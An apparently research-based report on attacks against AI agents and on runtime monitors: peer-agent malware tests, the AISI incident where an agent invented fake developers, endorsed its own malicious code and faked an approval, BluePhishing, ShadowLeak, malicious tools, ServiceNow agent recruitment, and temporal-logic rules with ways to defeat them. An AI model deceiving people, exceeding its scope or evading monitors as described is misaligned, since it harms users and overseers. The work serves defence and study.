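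The original paper's numbers are also inconsistent in places. One table shows Llama 3 8B running the malware in the direct test, while another shows it refusing. One passage gives the three rates as 46.2%, 69.2% and 84.6%, none of which can be a share of 17 models.

A revised version of the paper reports a much smaller gap. Lupinacci and colleagues tested 18 models with six malicious prompts in each setting, combining two wordings with three commands.

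| How the malicious request reached the agent | Original version: models that ran the malware | Revised version: models that ran the malware |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from a peer agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The revised version seems to count a model as vulnerable if any of the six prompts worked, which would raise every figure. The original tests used the combination of command and wording that was least effective for direct injection in the revised tests, so at least part of the difference between 41.2% and 82.4% seems to come from a weak direct attack. Claude 4 Sonnet, the only model that resisted all three attacks in the original tests, ran the malware for a peer agent in the revised ones.

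In a further test on three models, Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the general command tool with one built to run only `ping`, a program that checks whether a network address responds. An attacker could still add a second command after the address. This test reversed the order. The attack worked when the request came directly or from a document, but failed when it came from a peer because the called agents used only the address. With a tool built on `find`, a file-search program that has an option for running other commands, the attack also worked through a peer. Lupinacci and colleagues call the underlying flaw "capability implies permission", meaning that an agent runs a command because it has a tool that can.

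These results are good evidence that models will often carry out a harmful request from a peer, but they don't reliably show that models obey peers twice as readily as anyone else. The models tested are also old by late 2026. For Dana, I would give more weight to the flaw than to the percentages, because the records agent has a tool for releasing bank details, and a request to use it looks far more ordinary than an order to install hidden software.

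### Fake developers on GitHub

In July 2026, an agent made up fictitious people to deceive someone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

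The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of a sandbox to reach it. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to stop a model from helping with attacks. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents sometimes did the same when they had the right instructions.

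The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional network and found a real software project that matched them. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would download updates from this project, so it tried to plant malicious code there. It opened a GitHub account and submitted the code as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse.

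Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented names and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. In a fake bot message left for the next AI agent to read, it claimed that the pull request had been approved. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it from one account and, from a second, claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". According to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, the model planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after the denial so that the two would not look coordinated.

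The maintainer refused the code. SecurityBrief UK reports that after one rejection the agent called the malicious code an accident, made superficial changes and submitted it again. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it did not catch the deception as it happened. On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and then reviewed more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record.

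Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, though AISI had not expected deception this severe or sustained. AISI also can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real. Ten out of 122 is not a good estimate of how often agents deceive people. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The reuse is also a small example of shared credentials, since an outsider would have seen the same account throughout, with no sign that a different agent was using it.

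### Invented people and copied ones

AISI describes "fake identities", and nothing in its account suggests that the agent copied an existing developer. This matters for detection because an invented developer has no real account to compare with and no real person to ask. Both were available when a stranger copied the name of Ash's owner. Checking the second GitHub account's login would have found nothing wrong either, because the account belonged to whoever was using it.

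This case only partly fits the definition of identity spoofing in section 1. The agent presented its endorsement of its own code as an independent developer's, so the source was false, but it did not borrow a real principal's authority. The main falsehood was that two people had looked at the code. To expose it, a monitor would need to know that one agent controlled both accounts. GitHub's users could not easily know this, but the agent's trace would have contained the actions of both accounts. A monitor on AISI's side could have flagged the creation of a second account during the run without judging whether the code was malicious.

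The fake bot message is closer to Dana's case. It reported an approval that nobody had given, and it was meant for another agent. If that agent had checked the pull request's status on GitHub instead of believing the message, it would have found no approval.

### BluePhishing

An attacker can also get a false agent into a company by asking an employee to approve it. In November 2026, news sites reported on BluePhishing, a technique that researchers at the security company Proofpoint had developed against Entra Agent ID. It adapts consent phishing, in which an attacker persuades the victim to grant permissions to an application the attacker controls. The victim grants them through OAuth, a standard way of letting one service act in another, and never gives away a password.

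ilsoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* sets out the steps. The attacker creates a malicious blueprint in their own Microsoft environment and sends a consent link to an employee or administrator at the target company. If that person approves, Entra creates a local representative of the blueprint in the company's environment and gives it permission to create agent identities. The attacker, who still holds the original blueprint's credentials, uses them to create agents inside the company. These can inherit the blueprint's permissions and obtain access tokens, which are temporary digital passes, for Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft data.

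The malicious agent has a valid registration and a real employee's approval, but the employee is wrong about who controls the agent and what it is for. Authentication therefore succeeds at every step, as it does for the assistant in step 4, although here the approval is real and the attacker obtained it by deception. Despite the technique's name, the attacker doesn't need to copy a particular trusted agent.

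Proofpoint demonstrated the technique, and there is no report of criminals using it. ilsoftware.it states that the research is based on a proof of concept and does not describe an observed campaign, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access* (2026) suggests otherwise. Related methods make the threat plausible. In October 2025, Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) showed that an agent page built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio could lead users into consent phishing through its login button and then send their access tokens to an attacker. Attackers already use ordinary consent phishing. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes attackers who, since late 2025, have posed as government officials and journalists in a messaging app and sent links disguised as file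 sharing.

A monitor attached to Dana's assistant would miss BluePhishing, because the attacker's agents run elsewhere and need not exchange messages with hers. The company would have to check its Entra audit logs. But Proofpoint found that some inherited permissions don't appear in the administration portal or through Microsoft Graph, and that an investigator has to examine the access tokens to find them. One blueprint can produce up to 250 agent identities, but they all share its identifier, so a company that finds one malicious agent can use that identifier to trace the others.

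## What counts as data exfiltration, and how data leave through an agent

A transfer of data is exfiltration when the responsible principal has not authorised that recipient to receive those data for that purpose. This is why, at step 6 of Dana's case, the same email with the staff's bank details is theft in one run and routine business in the other.

The responsible principal is whoever has the authority to decide who gets the data, which is not always the user. Dana can approve the transfer to the accountant because her company has put her in charge of payroll. If she told the assistant to send the bank details to a friend who sells insurance, the transfer would be exfiltration even though the request really came from her. A monitor that checks only whether the user asked for an action would allow the transfer.

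Purpose matters because people rarely authorise a recipient for everything. In the harmless version of the example, Dana approves one transfer. If she asks the assistant a month later to query an invoice with the accountant, it might attach an updated list of bank details. He has received such a list before, but she has not approved sending this one, so the transfer is strictly unauthorised. Many companies would not mind, and a monitor that stopped every such email would soon annoy people. Someone has to decide how narrowly to read Dana's original permission, because a definition can't settle that.

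### Neighbouring cases

The harmless twin passes the test as an authorised disclosure, since Dana named the data and the recipient and had the right to do so. If the assistant reads more than its task needs, such as opening the payroll file while summarising invoices, and does nothing with the data, it has exceeded its authority, but nobody new has the data. However, when a company uses a model hosted by an outside provider, the provider receives whatever the agent reads. The company has usually agreed to that by contract, but it probably hasn't if an employee connects a private chatbot account to company files. In that case, reading alone can be a leak.

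In an accidental leak, the assistant might pick the wrong Martin from Dana's address book. Martin is an unauthorised recipient, so the email fits the broad definition above, but security teams usually keep the word "exfiltration" for transfers that somebody set out to cause. A monitor can rarely tell an accident from an attack when the email goes out, and it should stop the email either way. Dana can follow up an accident by asking Martin to delete the message, but after an attack the company has to find the text that misled the assistant and check what else the assistant did.

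*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tools, also uses "exfiltration" for an earlier step, when a tool saves the user's prompt to a local file for later collection. Under the definition used here, that step is preparation because the data haven't reached anyone yet, but it is still a good moment to intervene.

A harder case is a summary that reveals a secret without quoting it. Suppose the payroll file shows that two warehouse workers will leave in March, and the assistant emails a supplier to ask for smaller deliveries from April because the warehouse will be short-staffed. The email contains no name, figure or phrase from the file, but the supplier has learned about the departures. This counts as exfiltration because "data" has to mean what a recipient can learn from a message. Otherwise, anyone could get around the definition by rewording a secret. A filter that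 searches for copied text would let the email through, but a monitor that tracks where data came from might still connect it to the payroll file.

A secret can also leave in small parts. Suppose an outsider gets the assistant to reveal one digit of an eight-digit account number in each of eight replies. Each digit gives away about 3.3 bits (log₂10) and cuts the possible numbers by a factor of ten, so only 1,000 of the original 100 million remain after five replies. No single reply reveals the account number, so the definition has to cover everything the recipient has collected. A monitor needs a record of earlier turns to apply it this way, and the outsider may also spread the questions over several conversations or addresses.

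### Web requests

Opening a web page sends data as well as retrieving it. The agent has to send the server the address it wants, and it can add text to that address, which whoever runs the server can read. An agent that can browse can therefore send data out even if it has no email tool.

Radware (2025), a security company, used this route in an attack it called ShadowLeak. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that answers questions by gathering material from many sources. In the demonstration, the agent could read the user's Gmail inbox and browse the web. Radware reports that a single email with instructions hidden in its formatting made the agent send inbox data to an attacker. The agent had to process the email, but the user did not have to open it or click on anything.

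ShadowLeak's requests came from OpenAI's servers, so they didn't appear in the customer's network records. In earlier attacks of this kind, the user's device sent the data while loading an image, and a company could look for the request in its records. The mail service's log would show an agent reading a mailbox that it had permission to read. OpenAI's record of the web addresses the agent opened would be much better evidence, but the customer doesn't hold it. An investigator could also search the inbox for the malicious email's hidden text, unless someone had deleted the email.

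ShadowLeak also shows a gap in the AgentDojo defence from section 1 that limits the agent to the tools the user's request needs. If Dana asked for a summary of invoices and some research on the suppliers, this defence would remove outgoing email but leave browsing, which would be enough to leak the data.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025 and heard in September that OpenAI had fixed it. The first fix was incomplete, and OpenAI released another in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm about such flaws, but OpenAI's fixes suggest that this one was real. Radware did not report any theft from an actual customer.

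### Arguments passed to a malicious tool

A tool normally receives only the arguments that the model writes for it. A currency converter, for example, gets an amount and two currencies, but not the user's conversation with the agent. But in *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) built tools whose names and descriptions lead an agent to choose them and to hand over the user's request, the earlier conversation or the list of installed tools, as though the tools needed these to work.

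A language model wrote the tools' names and descriptions. Jia and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and adjusts to the scores they receive. An attempt scored 0 if a test agent ignored the tool. If the agent chose it, the attempt scored 1, plus up to 1 more for how much of the context appeared in the arguments the agent passed to the tool. The training used 800 simulated users in ten fields such as email, travel and finance. Each came with a request, three rounds of earlier conversation and three to five harmless tools.

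The main test used 200 other simulated users. To measure how much text the agent gave away, Jia and colleagues compared the arguments A with the true context C:

similarity = 1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

Here |A| and |C| are the lengths of the two texts in tokens, and Lev is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A verbatim copy scores 1. The similarity figures below cover only cases where the agent chose the malicious tool.

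| Model behind the agent | Chose the tool that sought the request | Similarity | Chose the tool that sought the conversation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training) | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 82% | 1.00 | 77% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 0.91 | 65% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 0.95 | 67% | 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71% | 0.99 | 70% | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 0.94 | 66% | 0.71 |
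| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.98 | 65% | 0.90 |

Once an agent chose the tool, it usually handed over nearly everything. The attack also worked when the test users came from a different dataset and from fields absent from the training; agents chose the tool 70% to 83% of the time.

The result was weaker on a real product. Jia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, twenty tools, one of them malicious. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, with a similarity of 0.77 when it did. The drop could come from the better model, the larger number of competing tools, or both, and the test can't show which. Jia and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more faithfully, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-5-mini chose the request-seeking tool more often than GPT-5.1 did, and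 Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower selection rate than any model in the table.

The experiment measured what agents put into the malicious tool's arguments, which a real attacker's tool would then forward to a server. The attacker would usually get little beyond what the user had typed, because the malicious tool was usually the first and only one the agent called. Dana's request would have leaked, but the assistant would not yet have fetched the bank details. Jia and colleagues leave the theft of later tool results to future work.

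The best record for this route is a log of the arguments in each tool call, which both the harness and a gateway can keep. A person reading the log would probably notice a whole conversation inside a call to a weather tool. Automating that judgement is harder because legitimate tools often need context, as a translation tool needs the text it translates. Sending the same argument can be an authorised disclosure if one publisher's tool receives it and exfiltration if another's does, so a monitor also needs a record of each tool's publisher and purpose.

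Checking tool descriptions before installation did little to catch malicious tools. Jia and colleagues ran four detectors on the descriptions of 200 malicious and 200 harmless tools. The detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. The detectors look for text that resembles an attack, but the malicious tools' descriptions read like ordinary product copy.

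Two methods that train the agent's model to resist injected instructions, StruQ and SecAlign, cut the selection rate for the request-seeking tool from 43% to 8% and 10%, respectively, on an older model, Llama-3-8B. Jia and colleagues attribute this mainly to damaged tool use. But the model picked the correct tool in harmless tasks only 18% of the time before the training, and 15% and 17% of the time after it. The quality of its arguments fell further, from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 and 2.57, but the damage still looks too small to explain most of the protection. The test doesn't show whether the same methods would protect a model that uses tools well.

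### Code inside a tool

A tool that runs on the user's computer usually inherits the agent's access to files, including the agent's memory, the company documents the agent consults, and the stored passwords and keys for other services. Even if the agent passes it no data, the tool's code can read those files and send them away while also doing its advertised job.

Hu and colleagues studied how easily an attacker could mass-produce such tools. They listed thirteen kinds of malicious behaviour, including file theft and deliberate slowness, and had language models write tools for each. A separate verifier program ran every tool in a controlled environment. To test for file theft, it created a file with known contents and accepted the tool only if a test server received the complete contents. It also rejected any tool whose code structure was too similar to that of an earlier tool, and the model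 tried again.

With the verifier, all of the file-stealing tools worked, compared with between 26% and 77% without it, depending on which of three models wrote them. Most of these tests used open models with their safety training removed, but models that still had it also succeeded every time and needed only slightly more attempts. With closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, a working tool cost between one and four cents on average.

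This process produced 1,300 standalone malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. Hu and colleagues also collected 10,573 real tools from public directories and hid malicious code in 5,727 of them. They kept the other 4,846, which came from 1,147 code repositories, as harmless examples. When they ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, all of them still worked as advertised.

They then tried six scanners. VirusTotal combines many antivirus engines, Bandit and Semgrep search code for risky patterns, and the other three use language models to inspect tools made for agents. The table gives the results for file theft. Its last column averages the published false-alarm rates for eleven categories of harmless tool, weighted by the number of repositories in each.

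| Scanner | Missed, standalone tools | Missed, code hidden in real tools | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 65% | 13% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 60% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 24% | 49% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 7% | 20% | under 1% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| Alarm from any of the six | 4% | 8% | 66% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that current scanners have limited effectiveness. That is fair for the thirteen behaviours as a whole but too pessimistic for file theft, where Cisco's scanner caught most of the malicious tools and almost never raised a false alarm. It did much worse on tools that only saved the user's prompt to a local file, missing 99 of the 100 standalone ones. Nobody had tuned the malicious tools to evade a particular scanner, as a determined attacker would.

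A scanner works before installation. A runtime monitor can still catch a malicious tool that the scanner missed, but the trace contains very little evidence. If Dana's assistant called a currency converter whose code secretly copied the payroll file, the trace would show a normal call with a normal answer. Step 3, where the assistant opens the payroll file, would be missing because the assistant never opened it. The evidence would be in the operating system's records, which would show the currency converter reading the payroll file and then connecting to an unfamiliar server. Harness checks and gateways miss this kind of activity, as Toyoda and colleagues found in the test described in section 1.

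### A second agent with wider access

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as reports of broken equipment. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another when one of them can't complete a task alone. In late 2025, the security company AppOmni published a test of that feature by its researcher Aaron Costello.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One could read and categorise tickets, and the other could read, create and change records across many tables. He then played a low-ranking employee who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed one with instructions hidden in its description. When the administrator asked the first agent about that ticket, the agent recruited the second, which copied the text of a restricted ticket into the employee's own, where the employee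 could read it.

Both agents worked with the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents by default take on the permissions of whoever starts the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. This is the confused deputy problem from section 1, with two agents as deputies instead of one. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a user administrator permissions and, where outgoing mail was enabled, to email the contents of records to an outside address.

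In the main test, the data moved from one ticket to another within the company's ServiceNow system, so a network filter would have had nothing to inspect. This was still exfiltration because the employee had no right to read the restricted ticket. The access log would be little help, since an administrator is allowed to open both tickets. The second ticket's edit history would be more useful because it would contain text from a record that the ticket's owner could not open. The clearest sign is that the administrator asked one agent to look at a ticket and another agent rewrote a record. AppOmni recommends comparing requests with actions in this way, and sells a product that does so.

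ServiceNow replied that the system had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello agreed in a sense, telling The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". The attack works only if the agents' tools can run without a person approving each action, and companies can require approval or put agents into separate teams. But Now Assist makes agents discoverable by default and groups those in the same channel into one team, often without the customer realising it. Customers who never changed those settings haven't really chosen to let an agent that reads tickets call on one that rewrites records, so it is still an open question whether the defaults are sensible, even though the software worked as intended.

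### Attempts on the open web

Researchers staged all four of these attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Google and the security company Forcepoint published evidence of what other people are attempting in the same week of April 2026.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Its researchers had the model Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place, then checked the remaining results by hand. Many of the planted instructions were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, or efforts to keep AI systems away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. Google's example of these appears to be a website author's experiment. Google found few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published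 in 2025.

Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33, or it could involve thousands of pages. The category includes attempts to delete files as well as attempts to steal data.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, describes hidden or misleading instructions on ten live websites. Only one site's instructions request secret data, in this case an API key, which is a password that one program uses to access another. Those instructions also mention a "flag", the usual word in hacking contests for the string that players have to find, so they may be part of an exercise. Two other sites try to make an agent send money, one of them $5,000 through PayPal. Several seem closer to mischief, such as a page that tells the AI to write a poem about corn.

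Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using web-based injection and that similar wording across sites suggests organised tooling. Google examined a far larger sample and mostly found individuals running experiments or pranks. Google's interpretation fits the ten examples better, except for the payment attempts, which are specific enough to take seriously.

Articles about prompt injection quote the phrases attackers use, which caused problems for both searches. A monitor that flagged those phrases in Dana's mailbox would raise a false alarm whenever she received a security newsletter that quoted them.

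Neither Google nor Forcepoint names a victim or reports a completed theft. Their searches could find planted instructions, but only the agents' own traces would show whether any agent had followed them. Common Crawl also leaves out private channels such as email and company tickets, which carried the instructions in the ShadowLeak and ServiceNow tests. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore only mildly reassuring, especially since a theft using ShadowLeak's method would not appear in the victim company's own network logs.

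## Rules about sequences of actions

A rule on a single tool call can cap the size of a payment, ban a tool or require confirmation before a deletion. It can't distinguish between Dana's two runs (section 1), because step 6 is the same call in both.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes a similar pair of runs in AgentDojo's simulated bank. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number is in the transaction history. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. A monitor has to compare the payment with the earlier tool calls to tell the two runs apart.

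Attackers can also build such sequences deliberately. *STAC* (2025) presents a benchmark of 483 attacks in which each tool call looks harmless but the calls together do damage. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, and defences that only change the agent's prompt gave limited protection. Monitors that use memory or track the source of data have done better against fixed attacks, but according to *STAC* they are untested against attackers who adapt the chain.

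### One rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. A monitor treats the trace as a list of events, each with a time, and checks a formula at every event. Dana's case needs three operators:

- □P, "always P", means that P is true at every event.
- ◆P, "once P", means that P is true now or was true at some earlier event.
- ◆[0,10 min] P means that P was true at some event within the last ten minutes.

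A rule also needs variables that range over data, so that it can require an approval for the same data and recipient as the email that follows, not just any approval before any email. Logicians call the combination metric first-order temporal logic, where "metric" refers to the time limits and "first-order" to the variables. Some rules also need arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, points out that basic past-time temporal logic cannot add up events, so a limit on a monitor's false-alarm rate over a rolling period requires an extension that can.

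In words, the rule for Dana's assistant is this: whenever data d go to an outside recipient r, either the agent never read d from a sensitive source, or the verified owner approved sending d to r within the last ten minutes. In symbols:

□ ∀d ∀r [ (send(d, r) ∧ outside(r)) → (¬◆ sensitive(d) ∨ ◆[0,10 min] approved(d, r)) ]

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ¬ "not", and → "if … then". The fact sensitive(d) becomes true when the agent reads d from a sensitive source, and approved(d, r) when Dana, as the verified owner, approves that transfer. The monitor looks for the opposite of the rule:

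send(d, r) ∧ outside(r) ∧ ◆ sensitive(d) ∧ ¬◆[0,10 min] approved(d, r)

The monitor therefore needs to store only which data came from sensitive sources and which approvals Dana gave in the last ten minutes. The table applies the rule to both runs, using invented times.

| Step and time | New facts in the attack | Check | New facts in the harmless twin | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9:00 | None | Passes | approved(bank details, accountant) | Passes |
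| 2, 9:01 | None | Passes | None | Passes |
| 3, 9:02 | sensitive(payroll file) | Passes | sensitive(payroll file) | Passes |
| 4, 9:03 | None | Passes | None | Passes |
| 5, 9:04 | sensitive(bank details) | Passes | sensitive(bank details) | Passes |
| 6, 9:05 | send(bank details, unknown outsider) | **Fails**: no approval | send(bank details, accountant) | Passes: approval is five minutes old |
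| 7, 9:06 | None | Passes | None | Passes |

Step 4 adds no fact in either run because the assistant's claim that Dana approved something isn't an approval by Dana. Under a looser rule that required only some earlier approval, the assistant's claim might count as one and let the attack through.

The twin passes only if the monitor can match the recipients. Dana approved a transfer to "the accountant" at step 1, before the assistant had his address, and step 6 contains only the address. The monitor needs a trusted source, such as a company list of suppliers' addresses, to connect the two. The time limit can also cause a false alarm. If the records agent took 15 minutes to reply, the rule would block the email to the accountant until Dana approved it again.

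### Checking a call before it runs

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that applies such rules while the model is still writing a tool call. Developers write the rules in a small language. Before(A, B) means that every call to A needs an earlier call to B, After(A, B) means that every call to A needs a later call to B, and Seq(A, B) means that the run must contain A followed by B. Rules can also compare arguments. For example, a shop's customer service agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email successfully and the order belongs to that customer.

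When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it provisionally to the trace. It translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together. The solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. An After rule can be unfulfilled for now because the required call may still come, but a broken Before rule cannot be repaired later, so Agent-C rejects the call. With an open model, it goes back to the start of the rejected call and has the model write another. If the model is available only through a company's interface, Agent-C has to prompt it again. After a set number of failures, it records an error instead of running anything. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a similar solver query for each decision and, when a call breaks a rule, identifies that call from the solver's answer.

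Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace obeys the rules, it still obeys them after any tool call that Agent-C returns is added. They tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The table covers the 115 honest tasks set in a shop and 17 adversarial ones they added, in which the customer wants something the shop's policy forbids.

| Model | Harm in adversarial tasks without Agent-C | Honest tasks completed within the rules, without Agent-C | The same, with Agent-C |
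|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |

With Agent-C, every model obeyed the rules in 100% of runs and did harm in none. Those figures are less impressive than they look because Agent-C enforces the same policy that the test scores, and the test counts harm only when the agent has broken that policy, so perfect obedience makes the harm rate zero by definition. The completion rates are more informative because they show that strict rules didn't stop the agents from doing their jobs, though they also count only runs that obeyed the policy, which favours Agent-C. The older guardrail AgentSpec did slightly better in one case, completing 38.7% of airline tasks with Qwen3-32B against Agent-C's 35.8%. Tasks took about eight minutes each with Agent-C, 44% longer than with no guardrail.

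The weak point for Dana is that the trace could record an approval she never gave. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called action_confirmed, which the model itself calls to record that the user has agreed. If the model mistakes the attacker's email for Dana's instruction, it could record her approval and so satisfy a Before rule. Feedback after a rejected call might prompt it to do this, since recording an approval is the easiest way to make the call compliant. The proof covers only the order of the calls, not whether Dana agreed. Agent-C's language also cannot express time limits, so the ten-minute condition would need a separate function that checks the age of the approval.

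### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested temporal rules only on agent runs that other researchers had recorded. They turned the tool calls into logs and checked the logs with MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. Their five general rules require approval before an agent takes a destructive action, switches off protections, makes a payment, sends data out, or changes devices or settings. Two narrower rules use variables. One flags a payment to an account that hasn't appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data, and the other flags an email to an address that hasn't appeared in a contact field.

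| Recorded runs and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all five general rules | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC, all five general rules | 71.8% of 483 | None in the benchmark |
| AgentDojo bank, any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% of 25 |
| AgentDojo bank, payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% of 25 |
| AgentDojo office, any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% of 46 |
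| AgentDojo office, email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% of 46 |

The AgentDojo rows come from GPT-4o with no defence. Kekatos and colleagues don't report precision, the share of alarms that point to a real attack, which depends on how common attacks are. The rates in the first row would give a precision of about 71% if half the runs were successful attacks and half were harmless, but about 2% if one run in a hundred were a successful attack. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the general rules to choose runs for human review, and advise against using them to block actions.

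The general rules did so poorly on harmless runs because they had almost no approvals to work with. None of AgentDojo's runs contains one, so "flag a payment without approval" became "flag every payment", which a list of keywords could do as well. Kekatos and colleagues explain that AgentDojo's user sends a single message, so never gets a turn to approve a proposed action. This is a narrow standard for approval, since Dana's request in the harmless twin is also a single message and clearly authorises the transfer. A monitor could in principle extract such permissions from AgentDojo's opening requests, but it would have to interpret ordinary prose. In τ-bench, where the agent must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of runs contain an explicit approval before the change.

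The narrower rules gave fewer false alarms but detected somewhat fewer attacks. The samples of harmless runs from one model are very small, but false alarms fell across many models. In 700 harmless bank runs, the narrower payment rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

These rules rely on the trace, and an attacker can write to parts of it. In each run that the rules had flagged, Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like a contact entry for the attacker. The line cancelled the alarm in 94% of the bank runs and 99% of the office runs. They then changed the rules to accept a contact only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the attack completely, with no change in detection or false alarms.

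The repair may not help Dana, though. Her assistant asks to read the email at step 2, so the email comes back from a lookup with the sender's address. If the attacker sends it from the address that is to receive the bank details, that address could become a known contact when the assistant opens the message. In AgentDojo, the attacker's address appears only in the body of the email, which is easier for the monitor to handle.

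Labelling the calls correctly is also difficult. The first version of the software recognised approvals by fragments of tool names, including "ack" for "acknowledge". "Slack" also contains "ack", so the software treated adding a user to a Slack team as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

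A replay cannot show what happens after a monitor blocks a call. The agent might give up, ask the user, or find another route to the same harm. A false alarm in a replay also doesn't show that the user would have lost any work. The rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, usually one call ahead, which leaves some room for prevention. Nobody could test Dana's ten-minute limit on these recordings, because neither AgentDojo nor STAC records when events happened. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test time limits. MonPoly handled those logs correctly. Under a 24-hour rule, it passed a transfer with 12-hour-old consent and flagged one with 48-hour-old consent. This confirms that the logic works, but doesn't show how often it would catch a real attack.

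### Can a fixed set of rules keep up?

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, argued in August that no fixed set of rules can catch more than a fraction of sufficiently varied attacks. The rules in question list forbidden patterns, each consisting of some trigger calls and a further call that must not follow within a few steps. Zhang's proof assumes that each rule catches exactly one pattern and that each attack follows exactly one. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that follow the i-th most common pattern, then n rules can catch at most the n most common patterns:

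share of attacks caught ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Eight rules can cover at most 8% of attacks when a hundred patterns are equally common. Zhang measures variety by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 bits when every attack follows the same pattern and 3 bits when eight patterns are equally common.

To test the idea, Zhang derived eight rules from attacks on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo and applied them to eight models. The rules caught 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek model, where entropy was 0.19 bits, but only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where entropy was 2.81 bits. Across the eight models, the correlation between entropy and the share of attacks caught was −0.87. Zhang proposes measuring entropy before deployment and, if it exceeds 2 bits, expecting such rules to catch less than 20% of attacks.

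The ceiling follows from the assumptions, but the claim about entropy doesn't. Suppose 90% of attacks follow one pattern and the rest are spread evenly over a million other patterns. Entropy is then about 2.5 bits, so rules should fail by Zhang's test, yet a single rule could catch 90% of the attacks.

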